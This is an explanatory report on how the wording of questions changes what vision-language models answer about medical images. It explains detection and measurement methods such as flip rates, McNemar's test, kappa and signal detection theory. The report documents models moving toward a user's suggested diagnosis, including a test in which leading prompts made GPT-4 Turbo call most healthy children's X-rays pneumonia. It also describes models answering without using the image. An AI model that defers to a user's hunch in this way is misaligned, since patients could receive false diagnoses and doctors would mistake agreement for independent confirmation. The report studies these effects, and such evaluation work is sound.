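# How prompt wording shifts what language models report in medical images

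## What counts as a framing effect when a model reads a medical image?

A framing effect is a change in a model's answer that comes from the wording of the question alone, where the wording adds no information about the patient. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, such as a chest X-ray, a skin photograph or a slide of tissue with a typed question, and answers in text. Its answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the image, sometimes when the wording should not matter. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which gives test scores for Google's open medical model, notes that changes to the prompts "sometimes had a significant effect" on the results.

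Take one chest X-ray and one finding: pleural effusion, which is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall. A user could type any of these:

- Is there a pleural effusion?
- Is there no pleural effusion?
- Does this film show fluid around the lung?
- This film shows a pleural effusion, correct?
- I'm fairly sure there is a pleural effusion. Is there one?
- The patient has heart failure and has been short of breath for a week. Is there a pleural effusion?

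Rewording a question about a chest X-ray doesn't change the film or the amount of fluid in the patient's chest. A sound reader would give the same answer whether the user wrote "pleural effusion" or "fluid around the lung", or added "correct?" at the end, and would give opposite answers to "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there no effusion?" Mentioning that the patient has heart failure can reasonably change the answer, because heart failure makes fluid more likely. It is harder to say whether the user's own opinion should affect the answer.

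### From a picture to a "yes"

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, is a good worked example because Google has published its design and built MedGemma on it.

The picture first goes through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers. Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder then divides the picture into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, produces one list of numbers (a "token") for each of the 4,096 patches, and pools these into 256. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls these 256 "soft tokens". They function like words in a text, though none of them stands for a word.

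A tokenizer processes the question separately from the image, splitting it into words and pieces of words, each of which gets its own list of numbers. The model then joins the image tokens and text tokens into a single sequence. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes this step in an older Google model with the same general design, where one extra layer converts the image tokens to the same length as the word tokens, and the image tokens go first. The language model then passes the whole sequence through its layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3), updating each position with information from others. Finally, it assigns each of the about 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of being the next token in the reply.

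In this design, the encoder never receives the question, so it produces the same 256 tokens whether the user asks about fluid or about the absence of fluid. Any difference in output between two wordings must therefore arise in the language model, which processes the text and image together. Medical training does not change this design. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google tuned the first MedGemma's encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches of tissue, and then retrained the language model to work with the new encoder. Most sizes of the newer Gemma 4 also have an encoder, with a per-image limit that ranges from 70 to 1,120 tokens, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Closed models may differ. According to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's image encoder.

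Now for the "yes". Suppose that after "Is there a pleural effusion?" the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.50, and spreads the other 0.20 over everything else it might have written. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, throw away the remainder and rescale:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

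If the software always picks the more likely word, it answers "yes" only when the score is above 0.5. The score here was 0.375, so the user sees "no", just as they would with a score of 0.01, even though a small effect from the wording can raise 0.375 above 0.5 far more easily than 0.01.

This score's reliability depends on how often the model starts its answer with "yes" or "no". *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) found that first-word probabilities agreed closely with the full written answer, even in models that do not always open with either word. But *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) found large differences among several X-ray models. CheXOne-3B put nearly all its probability on the two words, while NV-Reason-CXR-3B put very little on either, so its score mostly compared two unlikely openings. Such a score can still sort X-rays, but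 it is a poor guide to how confident the model's ordinary answer would be.

### Thresholds and errors

The cut-off of 0.5 is a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as "yes". The choice of 0.5 has no medical basis. Here are invented scores for eight X-rays and the resulting answers under two different thresholds.

| X-ray | Effusion present? | Score | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 0.25 |
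|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 0.45 | no | yes |
| C | yes | 0.30 | no | yes |
| D | yes | 0.10 | no | no |
| E | no | 0.40 | no | yes |
| F | no | 0.08 | no | no |
| G | no | 0.05 | no | no |
| H | no | 0.02 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is 1 in 4 and specificity is 4 in 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes both 3 in 4, with no change to the model.

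AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank diseased films above healthy ones, regardless of the cutoff. Pairing each of the four diseased films with each of the four healthy ones gives 16 pairs. The diseased film has the higher score in 14 of them, and the two exceptions are the pairs in which healthy film E outscores diseased films C and D. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

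Suppose a new wording adds 0.15 to every score. At the old threshold of 0.5, films B and E switch from "no" to "yes", so sensitivity rises to 2 in 4 and specificity drops to 3 in 4. The AUROC stays at 0.875 because the films are still in the same order, and raising the threshold to 0.65 would restore the original answers. A different wording might instead change the order, which can lower the AUROC, and no change of threshold would reverse that. Counting changed answers is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

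A real model's decision threshold can be badly placed before anyone changes the prompt's wording. Wienholt and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B whether chest films showed no abnormal finding, using 668 test images that five radiologists had labelled. The model separated normal from abnormal films well, with an AUROC of 0.921, but at the default threshold it answered "no" for every film and so recognised none of the normal ones. With the threshold at 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of the normal films and correctly rejected 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 labels they checked.

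Accuracy alone can hide this kind of failure. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that LLaVA-Med-7B, an open medical VLM, said "yes" to all 2,513 of the chest X-ray questions it answered. Its accuracy on questions about whether a finding was present was 59.7%, because many of the findings were present. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 50%, which is chance level. A model that always says "yes" also gives the same answer when the user swaps one phrase for a synonym, so consistency alone doesn't show competence. Such a model would contradict itself if asked both "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is there no pleural effusion?"

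### Four ways to change the wording

A leading prompt names, presupposes or hints at a particular answer, as in "This film shows a pleural effusion, correct?" Complementary questions are pairs in which the correct answer to exactly one question is yes, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is there no pleural effusion?" A paraphrase is a rewording that should have the same correct answer for every possible image. A user can also keep the question the same and add an opinion or some context before it.

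*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) points out that no yes/no question is neutral, because it has to name one of the two options. Even "Is there a pleural effusion?" is slightly leading. A framing effect on a yes/no question therefore has to be a difference between two wordings. Multiple-choice questions can be neutral, and the paper tested nine open models on text-only questions about law, medicine and finance. The models scored 55–62% on the neutral version, 70–90% when the question named the correct option, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one, although two models scored slightly higher with a wrong option named than on the neutral version. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares wordings in its text-only tests of language models. It presents every item once with the biasing element and once without, and counts only the difference.

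The instructions given with two complementary questions can stop them from being complementary. Wienholt and colleagues' chest X-ray prompt instructs the model to answer "no" if the image contradicts the statement or is indeterminate. That rule is sensible for one question, but if the film is too hazy to tell, a model that follows it will answer "no" to both "The imaging shows a pleural effusion" and "The imaging shows no pleural effusion". The two answers don't contradict each other, because "no" here means "no, or can't tell".

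Paraphrases are the easiest wording changes to get wrong, because they can change the question itself. Some are plainly harmless. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a test of VLMs on images of unusual anatomy, used polite, direct and terse versions of the instruction before the question. Translation into everyday language is riskier. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a text-only study of patients' questions, turned "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" into "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" Uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare type of womb cancer, and what works for other types may not work for it, so a model that answers the two questions differently may be right both times.

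Some researchers also use "framing" to mean a change of answer format. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions about everyday photographs that a model had answered correctly in its own words and asked them again as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Three model families lost more than 15% of their correct answers on one benchmark. This effect is closely related to those in this report, which mostly involve changes of wording within one format.

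### When the text should change the answer

Radiologists are right to ask for the clinical history. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes the history as crucial to diagnosis and lists incomplete request forms among the causes of wrong readings. The history matters because it informs the prior (the probability of disease before anyone sees the image), which Bayes' rule combines with the evidence from the image.

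For pleural effusion at the default threshold, MedGemma-27B had a sensitivity of 0.700 and a specificity of 0.900 in the tests by Wienholt and colleagues. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of all patients sent for a chest X-ray have an effusion, but 40% of those with heart failure and a week of breathlessness do. The model looks at the film and answers "yes". Then:

probability of effusion = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

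Without the history this is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%. With the history it is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.06), or about 82%. If the model had answered "no", the figures would have been about 4% and 18%. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups of patients. The same reading of the same film can therefore leave an effusion slightly unlikely in one patient and very likely in another, so a VLM should take the history into account.

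A "yes" reading of the film multiplies the odds of effusion by seven, because "yes" is seven times as common among patients with an effusion (70%) as among those without (10%). Similarly, a prompt's wording is evidence of disease only if people use it more often for patients who have the disease. In an experiment that gives the model both wordings for every film, each wording is equally common among patients with and without the disease, so it multiplies the odds by exactly one and should not change the probability.

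In a clinic, the wording of a prompt can carry some information about the image, and somebody could defend a suggestible model for that reason. A doctor who types "This film shows a pleural effusion, correct?" probably has a reason to suspect one, and "I'm fairly sure there is an effusion" is stronger evidence. But the model usually cannot tell how reliable the person typing is, and the doctor generally wants a second opinion. If the model moves towards the doctor's hunch and the doctor then takes the agreement as confirmation, the doctor has counted the same hunch twice.

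### Framing in people

The term "framing effect" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. In a second group of 155, 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

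Framing also affects medical choices. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, while others read how many die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% preferred radiation when the figures described survival and 44% when they described deaths, and that the shift was no smaller among experienced physicians. This violates what they call invariance, the rule that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice.

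Those experiments concern preferences, so nobody can show that a respondent who picked radiation was mistaken. But a question about an X-ray has a correct answer, so when a model says "yes" to one wording and "no" to a true paraphrase, one of the two replies is wrong.

Radiologists are also prone to framing bias, which *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* defines as reading the image only within the frame that the referral sets. Direct studies of cognitive bias are few, at least in breast imaging, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a request for a CT scan that reads "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease". A radiologist who reads it may attribute a mass in the bowel to Crohn's, an inflammatory disease, and discount cancer. The patient's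 age and the mass are facts that belong in the radiologist's prior, but "probable Crohn's disease" is somebody's guess, quite possibly based on those same two facts. If so, a radiologist who treats the guess as further evidence counts them twice.

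## How is a framing effect detected and measured?

The basic experiment keeps the image fixed and changes only the prompt's wording. A researcher takes a set of images with known diagnoses, writes two or more prompts that should have the same correct answer, gives the model every image with every prompt, and compares the answers image by image. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, for example, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested four open VLMs with six wordings on 50 positive and 50 negative images for each of four diagnoses.

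Each image should appear under every wording. If one group of X-rays came with the neutral question and another with the leading one, a difference in "yes" answers might only mean that one group had larger effusions.

Each question also needs a new session. In an ongoing chat, the model processes its earlier answer along with the new question, so its response to a second wording partly reflects its first answer. *Step into the era of large multimodal models*, an early study of GPT-4V from late 2023, opened a new chat window for every question and generated each answer three times.

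Repeats are necessary because the software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word. McLaughlin and colleagues ran all their models at zero, but Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, could not do this with GPT-5 and used its default temperature. Studies often omit these details. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 41.1% gave their full prompts, 22.8% reported how many times they ran each query, and 16.7% mentioned temperature or a similar setting.

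### How much do answers vary when nothing changes?

To show a framing effect, a researcher has to show that answers differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, which means measuring both. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of the two measures from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between runs under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. In their text-only study of diagnosis, the researchers ran each of five prompts 100 times on every case.

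The variation between identical runs can be as large as the effect a researcher is looking for. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* describes three identical runs in which a model classified 408 items. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1–96.6% of the items. If a researcher had reworded the prompt between two of those runs and 4% of the answers had changed, run-to-run variation alone could have caused the difference.

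Counting changed answers is also a weak way to find a small effect when sampling is random. Suppose that for one film the model says "yes" with probability 0.6 under wording A and 0.7 under wording B. Then:

- two answers to A differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- two answers to B differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42
- an answer to A and an answer to B differ with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

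If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, two answers to different wordings will disagree 46% of the time, while two answers to the same wording will disagree 45% of the time on average. The gap is only 1 point because it equals the square of the real difference, (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. A researcher who compares the share of "yes" answers over many repeats, or reads the model's probabilities directly, sees the whole 10-point shift.

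### Counting changed answers

This invented example uses 50 diseased and 50 healthy images, a neutral prompt and a leading prompt. The sampling is fixed, and every answer that changes goes from "no" to "yes".

| | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images called diseased | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy images called diseased | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
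| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The leading prompt changed 30 of the 100 answers but left accuracy the same, because it corrected 15 answers on diseased images and made 15 answers on healthy images wrong.

The simplest measure is the change in the rate of "yes":

change = share of "yes" under the new prompt − share of "yes" under the old one

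The signed difference here is +30 percentage points. It shows the direction of the effect, but changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a prompt that changed 20 answers to "yes" and 20 others to "no" would have a signed difference of zero. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gives questionnaires to language models under two prompts, therefore reports both the average signed difference and the average absolute difference.

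The flip rate per pair counts changes in both directions:

flip rate per pair = pairs with different answers / all pairs

A pair is one image with two wordings of the same question. In the example, the answer changed in 30 of 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 30%. The rate would be the same if every change had gone in the opposite direction.

McNemar's test is the standard check on whether a shift between two paired sets of yes/no answers could be chance. It uses only the answers that changed:

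χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of answers that went from "no" to "yes" and b the number that went from "yes" to "no". In the example this is 30² / 30 = 30, far above the value of 3.84 that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. If the researcher instead counts answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, the result is (15 − 15)² / 30 = 0. Both results are correct: the prompt changed what the model answered and did not change how often it was right. A result of zero can therefore hide a lot of flips. When few answers change, an exact version based on the binomial distribution is safer, and Cochran's Q extends the test to three or more wordings. Such tests are rare in practice. Suh and colleagues found 82 radiology studies that compared three or more readers, human or machine, of which only 11 used a statistical method designed for that.

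The negative flip rate covers only the harmful changes:

negative flip rate = answers that went from right to wrong / answers that were right at first

That is 15 of 70, or 21%. Dividing by all 100 images instead would give 15%, and it isn't always clear which denominator a study used. Restrepo and colleagues print the formula above, but their numbers fit division by all cases better. They report a negative flip rate of 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was right in 83% of cases at first and in 17% after they replaced the patient's report with a contradictory one from somebody else. If 66% of the correct answers had flipped, at least 28% of all cases would still have been right, whereas flips in 66% of all cases would leave the reported 17%. With either denominator, the measure leaves out answers that went from wrong to right, so it can be high for a prompt that does no net harm.

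### Why the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases

Some studies count a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer:

flip rate per question = questions with at least one changed answer / all questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions with several paraphrases each, use this definition because a doctor who meets one contradiction has reason to doubt the tool. Its drawback is that every additional paraphrase is another chance to flip. If each paraphrase changes the answer with probability r, independently of the others, then with k paraphrases:

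flip rate per question = 1 − (1 − r)^k

For MedGemma-4B on X-rays from a Boston hospital, the flip rate per pair was 4.8%. Putting r = 0.048 into the formula gives figures close to the ones they observed:

| Paraphrases per question | Questions | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,247 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 2,018 | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 1,733 | 21.8% | 18.2% |

The observed rates are a little lower, probably because flips cluster. A film whose score is close to the threshold may flip under several paraphrases, but the question still counts only once. The same model on the same hospital's films has a flip rate of about 5% or about 18%, depending on the definition. Flips per question can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

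Both versions also depend on which wording counts as the original. An alternative that treats all wordings equally is the share of wording pairs that produce different answers. On a subset of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that this share correlated closely with their own measure (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order.

### Agreement beyond chance

Fleiss' kappa summarises agreement across any number of wordings and corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

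κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer on an image, averaged over images. E is the agreement expected if the model gave its "yes" and "no" answers at random in their overall proportions. It equals the square of the share of "yes" plus the square of the share of "no". Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa can be misleading when a model rarely answers "yes". Suppose a researcher tries four wordings on 100 images. The model answers "no" to all four on 96 images, and "yes" to just one wording on each of the other four. A is 0.98, but E is 0.9802, so kappa is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. Now suppose the model gives four "yes" answers on 48 images, four "no" answers on another 48, and splits three to one on the last four, with "yes" in the majority on two and "no" on the other two. The wordings disagree as often as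 before, so A is again 0.98, but E is 0.5 and kappa is 0.96. If a model always gives the same answer, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Kappa can be high even when many questions show some disagreement, so it's best to also report the share of questions with full agreement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people mark language models' answers to text questions under 12 prompt templates. On a set of mathematics problems, kappa was 0.79, and the marks were the same across all 12 templates for 68% of questions. On a set of science questions, kappa was slightly lower, at 0.77, but the marks were the same across all 12 for 86%.

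### The complement gap

All the measures so far use final answers. With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can also test whether they fit together. The probability of a finding and the probability of its absence must add up to 1, and the complement gap is the amount by which they fail to:

complement gap = p(finding) + p(no finding) − 1

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for "Is there a pleural effusion?" and 0.6 for "Is there no pleural effusion?", the gap is 0.7 − (1 − 0.6) = +0.3. Across the two questions, the model leans towards "yes" if the gap is positive and "no" if it is negative.

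The idea comes from research on whether judgements obey the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested language models against several such rules and found systematic violations similar to people's. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, a related rule, and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them.

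A model can have a gap of zero without being right or even using the image, for example by answering 0.5 to every question. Positive and negative gaps also cancel in an average, so the mean absolute gap is needed alongside the mean. The gap is also unreliable when the probabilities used to calculate it are poor, which can be the case if a model seldom begins its reply with "yes" or "no".

### A moved threshold or lost discrimination?

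The leading prompt in the invented example may have only moved the model's threshold for reporting disease, or it may also have changed how well the model tells diseased from healthy images. Signal detection theory separates these two effects using only sensitivity and specificity.

The theory treats each image as producing some amount of evidence for disease, and the model as saying "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, define the two quantities that matter. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from diseased and from healthy cases, in units of the spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for the share of diseased images called diseased (the sensitivity) and F for the share of healthy images called diseased (1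 − specificity):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no", and a negative c means it is biased toward "yes".

For the neutral prompt, z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is about 0.29. For the leading prompt, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.50) = 0, so d′ is about 1.28 and c is about −0.64. Most of the change is in the threshold, c. If the prompt had moved only the threshold and left d′ at 1.10, sensitivity would have been 0.86 at a specificity of 0.50, and the model would have found 43 of the 50 diseased images instead of 45.

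Two more images out of 50 are weak evidence that the prompt improved anything. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the change in d′ would be about 0.40, twice the observed change of 0.19. The standard error of the change in c would be about 0.20, much smaller than the observed fall of 0.93. The answers are paired, so a proper analysis would resample whole images, each with its answers to both prompts. If the leading prompt had instead produced a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of only 0.30, c would have fallen to −0.90 and d′ to 0.76, a loss of discrimination that no change of threshold could recover.

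Published figures show both patterns. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* reports sensitivity and specificity for several older models under different prompts. When background was added to a minimal prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's sensitivity rose from 0.45 to 0.62 and its specificity fell from 0.84 to 0.70. By the formulas above, c fell from 0.56 to 0.11, while d′ barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.83. When a prompt with worked examples replaced the minimal one, GPT-4o's sensitivity rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and its specificity fell from 0.91 to 0.75. This lowered c from 0.62 to 0.17, but also lowered d′ from 1.44 to 1.01. The prompts differed in more than wording, so these figures are more useful as examples of the arithmetic than as evidence of a framing effect.

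The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count of "yes" answers and one case to each total. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people looking for hazards in images, replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. The choice of correction makes almost no difference with 50 images but can affect the results with ten.

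A bigger worry is that the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. If that is wrong, a pure change of threshold can look like a change in d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models judging text, using prompts meant to change only the models' bias. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 usable comparisons and d′ in three, with an average shift in d′ of 0.10 across all 14. The formulas are therefore good enough for the invented example, but not for claims about very small changes in d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise found that the kind of system prompt affected the criterion much more than discrimination in 13 models deciding whether to refuse a request. Both studies used text only. When a study of images has the model's scores as well as its answers, AUROC is a better test of discrimination because it doesn't assume bell curves.

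The criterion also mixes reluctance to report disease with a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues separate the two by also asking reversed questions, in which "no" means what "yes" meant before. If t is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "no", the criterion is t + b with the ordinary wording and t − b with the reversed wording. The average of the two is t, and half the difference is b. They tried this on 16 language models that had to judge whether using a tool was wise. In four of them, the apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "no", while the other 12 were still reluctant after removing that preference. To use the same method on X-rays, researchers would need to ask both "Is there an effusion?" and "Is the film free of effusion?"

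### Does the answer depend on the image at all?

A model that ignores the picture can be perfectly consistent. Two measures guard against this:

text-only agreement = answers that stay the same without the real image / all answers

swap sensitivity = answers that change when another patient's image replaces the real one / all answers

Researchers remove or replace the image in different ways. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) leaves it out, and also tries a black square and five images from other patients. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) uses a blank picture, no picture, and an unrelated photograph. None of these is a perfect control. A model that has seen few blank X-rays in training may respond to how unusual the input is, a problem that using another patient's film avoids.

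What counts as a good value for either measure depends on how common the disease is in the test set. If 10% of patients have the disease, a perfect reader that answers "no" when shown a blank has a text-only agreement of 90%, because "no" is the right answer for 90% of the real films. Its swap sensitivity is only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, because most swaps replace one healthy patient's image with another's. If half the patients had the disease, both figures would be 50%. Restrepo and colleagues avoid the problem by always choosing the replacement image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so a reader relying on the image should change its answer every time.

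*Consistent but Dangerous* combines the two kinds of test. It sorts each case by whether the answer stays the same across five paraphrases and whether it changes when the image is removed. A case is "dangerous" if the answer stays the same in both tests. This label is too harsh for some cases, because a model may examine a healthy film properly, answer "no", and also answer "no" without the image. The paper therefore treats its count as an upper bound on reliance on text. The test needs only one additional run per case, and it catches models that a flip rate would rank as best.

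Another weakness of yes/no questions is that neither answer is right for a blank picture. Nam and colleagues added "none of the above" to their multiple-choice questions about mammograms. They then subtracted the rate at which a model chose that option with the real mammogram from the rate without it. Without this subtraction, a model that always chose "none of the above" would appear to handle missing images very well.

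### Are the paraphrases really equivalent?

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a flipped answer is the researcher's mistake. PSF-Med has the most thorough published check for this. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases per question, and GPT-5-mini then kept only those that would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. It rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases built on negation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%).

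Some of the paraphrases may still change the meaning of the question. The two judges disagreed on 8.4% of pairs, while MedGemma-4B's flip rate was 4.8% per pair. Disagreement between judges doesn't prove that a paraphrase is bad, but even a small share of bad ones could account for many of the flips. Some published examples are doubtful. One treats "collapsed lung" as a paraphrase of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Another treats "lung collapse" as a paraphrase of atelectasis, in which part of the lung itself loses its air. These are different conditions, and a model could reasonably be unsure which one the everyday phrase means. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen the validation. Radiologists could estimate how much of the flip rate comes from valid paraphrases by checking a sample of the 92,856 paraphrases, mixing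 those that caused flips with some that didn't.

### Refusals and answers that nobody can parse

Models sometimes reply "possibly", decline to diagnose, or write something like "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", which a keyword search could count as a yes or a no. PSF-Med excludes such replies, which is reasonable if they are rare and equally common under each wording, but these conditions often don't hold.

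McLaughlin and colleagues show how much a model's score can depend on the way refusals are counted. They calculate F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, once without refusals and once with refusals counted as errors. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to say in one word whether a chest X-ray contained pneumonia, it refused on 84 of 100 images, was right on 15 and wrong on one. Its F1 was 93 without the refusals and 15 with them. Judged by the 93 alone, this prompt would have been the best of the six. The change in the refusal rate is worth reporting separately, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* does for unanswered questionnaire items.

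Some researchers word the prompt to prevent refusals, which is itself a framing. The early GPT-4V study told the model it was representing artificial intelligence in a diagnostic challenge. This is acceptable if every prompt being compared includes it, but the results then apply to a model that has been told it is in a contest.

The software that scores the answers can also create apparent framing effects. Hua and colleagues tested Gemma 2 on science questions under 12 templates. When they scored it by the likelihood of each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation was 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring method. Rewording a model judge's instructions can also change its labels, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025)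 tests the judge's prompt separately from the prompt under study. Nam and colleagues compared their rule-based program for reading explanations with a human annotator on 120 cases and found exact agreement on 80.8%. When a program and a person disagree on about one case in five, a five-point difference between prompts means little unless the program makes the same errors under both.

### Models that always give one answer

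On balanced data, a model that says "yes" to everything has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67, so F1 can make it look better than it is. In the pneumonia test by McLaughlin and colleagues, LLaVA-Med got 50 of 100 images right under each of six wordings, but its F1 was 0 on the two multiple-choice prompts and 67 on the other four. This would result if it called every image negative on the multiple-choice prompts and positive on the others. Its flip rate would then be 0% between prompts in the same group and 100% between prompts in different groups, while d′ would be zero for all six.

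Readers can identify such a model immediately if a study reports the number of "yes" answers on diseased and on healthy images separately for each prompt. They can also use the four counts for a pair of prompts to recompute the change in the "yes" rate, sensitivity, specificity, d′ and c. Calculating the flip rates and McNemar's test also requires the answers matched image by image.

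## What happens when the question suggests the disease?

A prompt that hints at a disease usually makes a model report that disease more often, in healthy patients as well as sick ones.

### An early test on children's chest X-rays

In a 2024 conference abstract, *Prompt-Induced Bias in Vision Language Models*, Li and Chong tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 chest X-rays of children aged one to five. They drew the X-rays at random from a public collection of 5,856 from a hospital in Guangzhou. Half of the 200 showed pneumonia and half were normal, and the model had to classify each one. Li and Chong used four prompts, labeled neutral, query positive, clinically symptomatic and leading answer. The labels suggest that the last three are increasingly leading, with one naming pneumonia, the next mentioning symptoms and the last supplying the answer.

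Sensitivity rose as the prompt suggested pneumonia more strongly, from 0.18 under the neutral prompt (18 of the 100 pneumonias) to 0.99 under the leading one (99 of 100). But the model's ability to distinguish images with pneumonia from those without it stayed near or below chance (an AUROC of 0.5), with AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.53 for all four prompts.

These figures also put limits on the specificity. If a model gives only yes/no answers, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, that average is the same as accuracy, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, point out about their own test. So, if Li and Chong calculated the AUROC from the model's answers:

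specificity = 2 × AUROC − sensitivity

For the leading prompt, specificity was at most 2 × 0.53 − 0.99, or 0.07, so the model called at least 93 of the 100 healthy children ill. For the neutral prompt, specificity was between 0.52 and 0.88, which means 12 to 48 false alarms. The leading prompt therefore produced 81 more correct "pneumonia" answers than the neutral prompt, and 45 to 88 more wrong ones.

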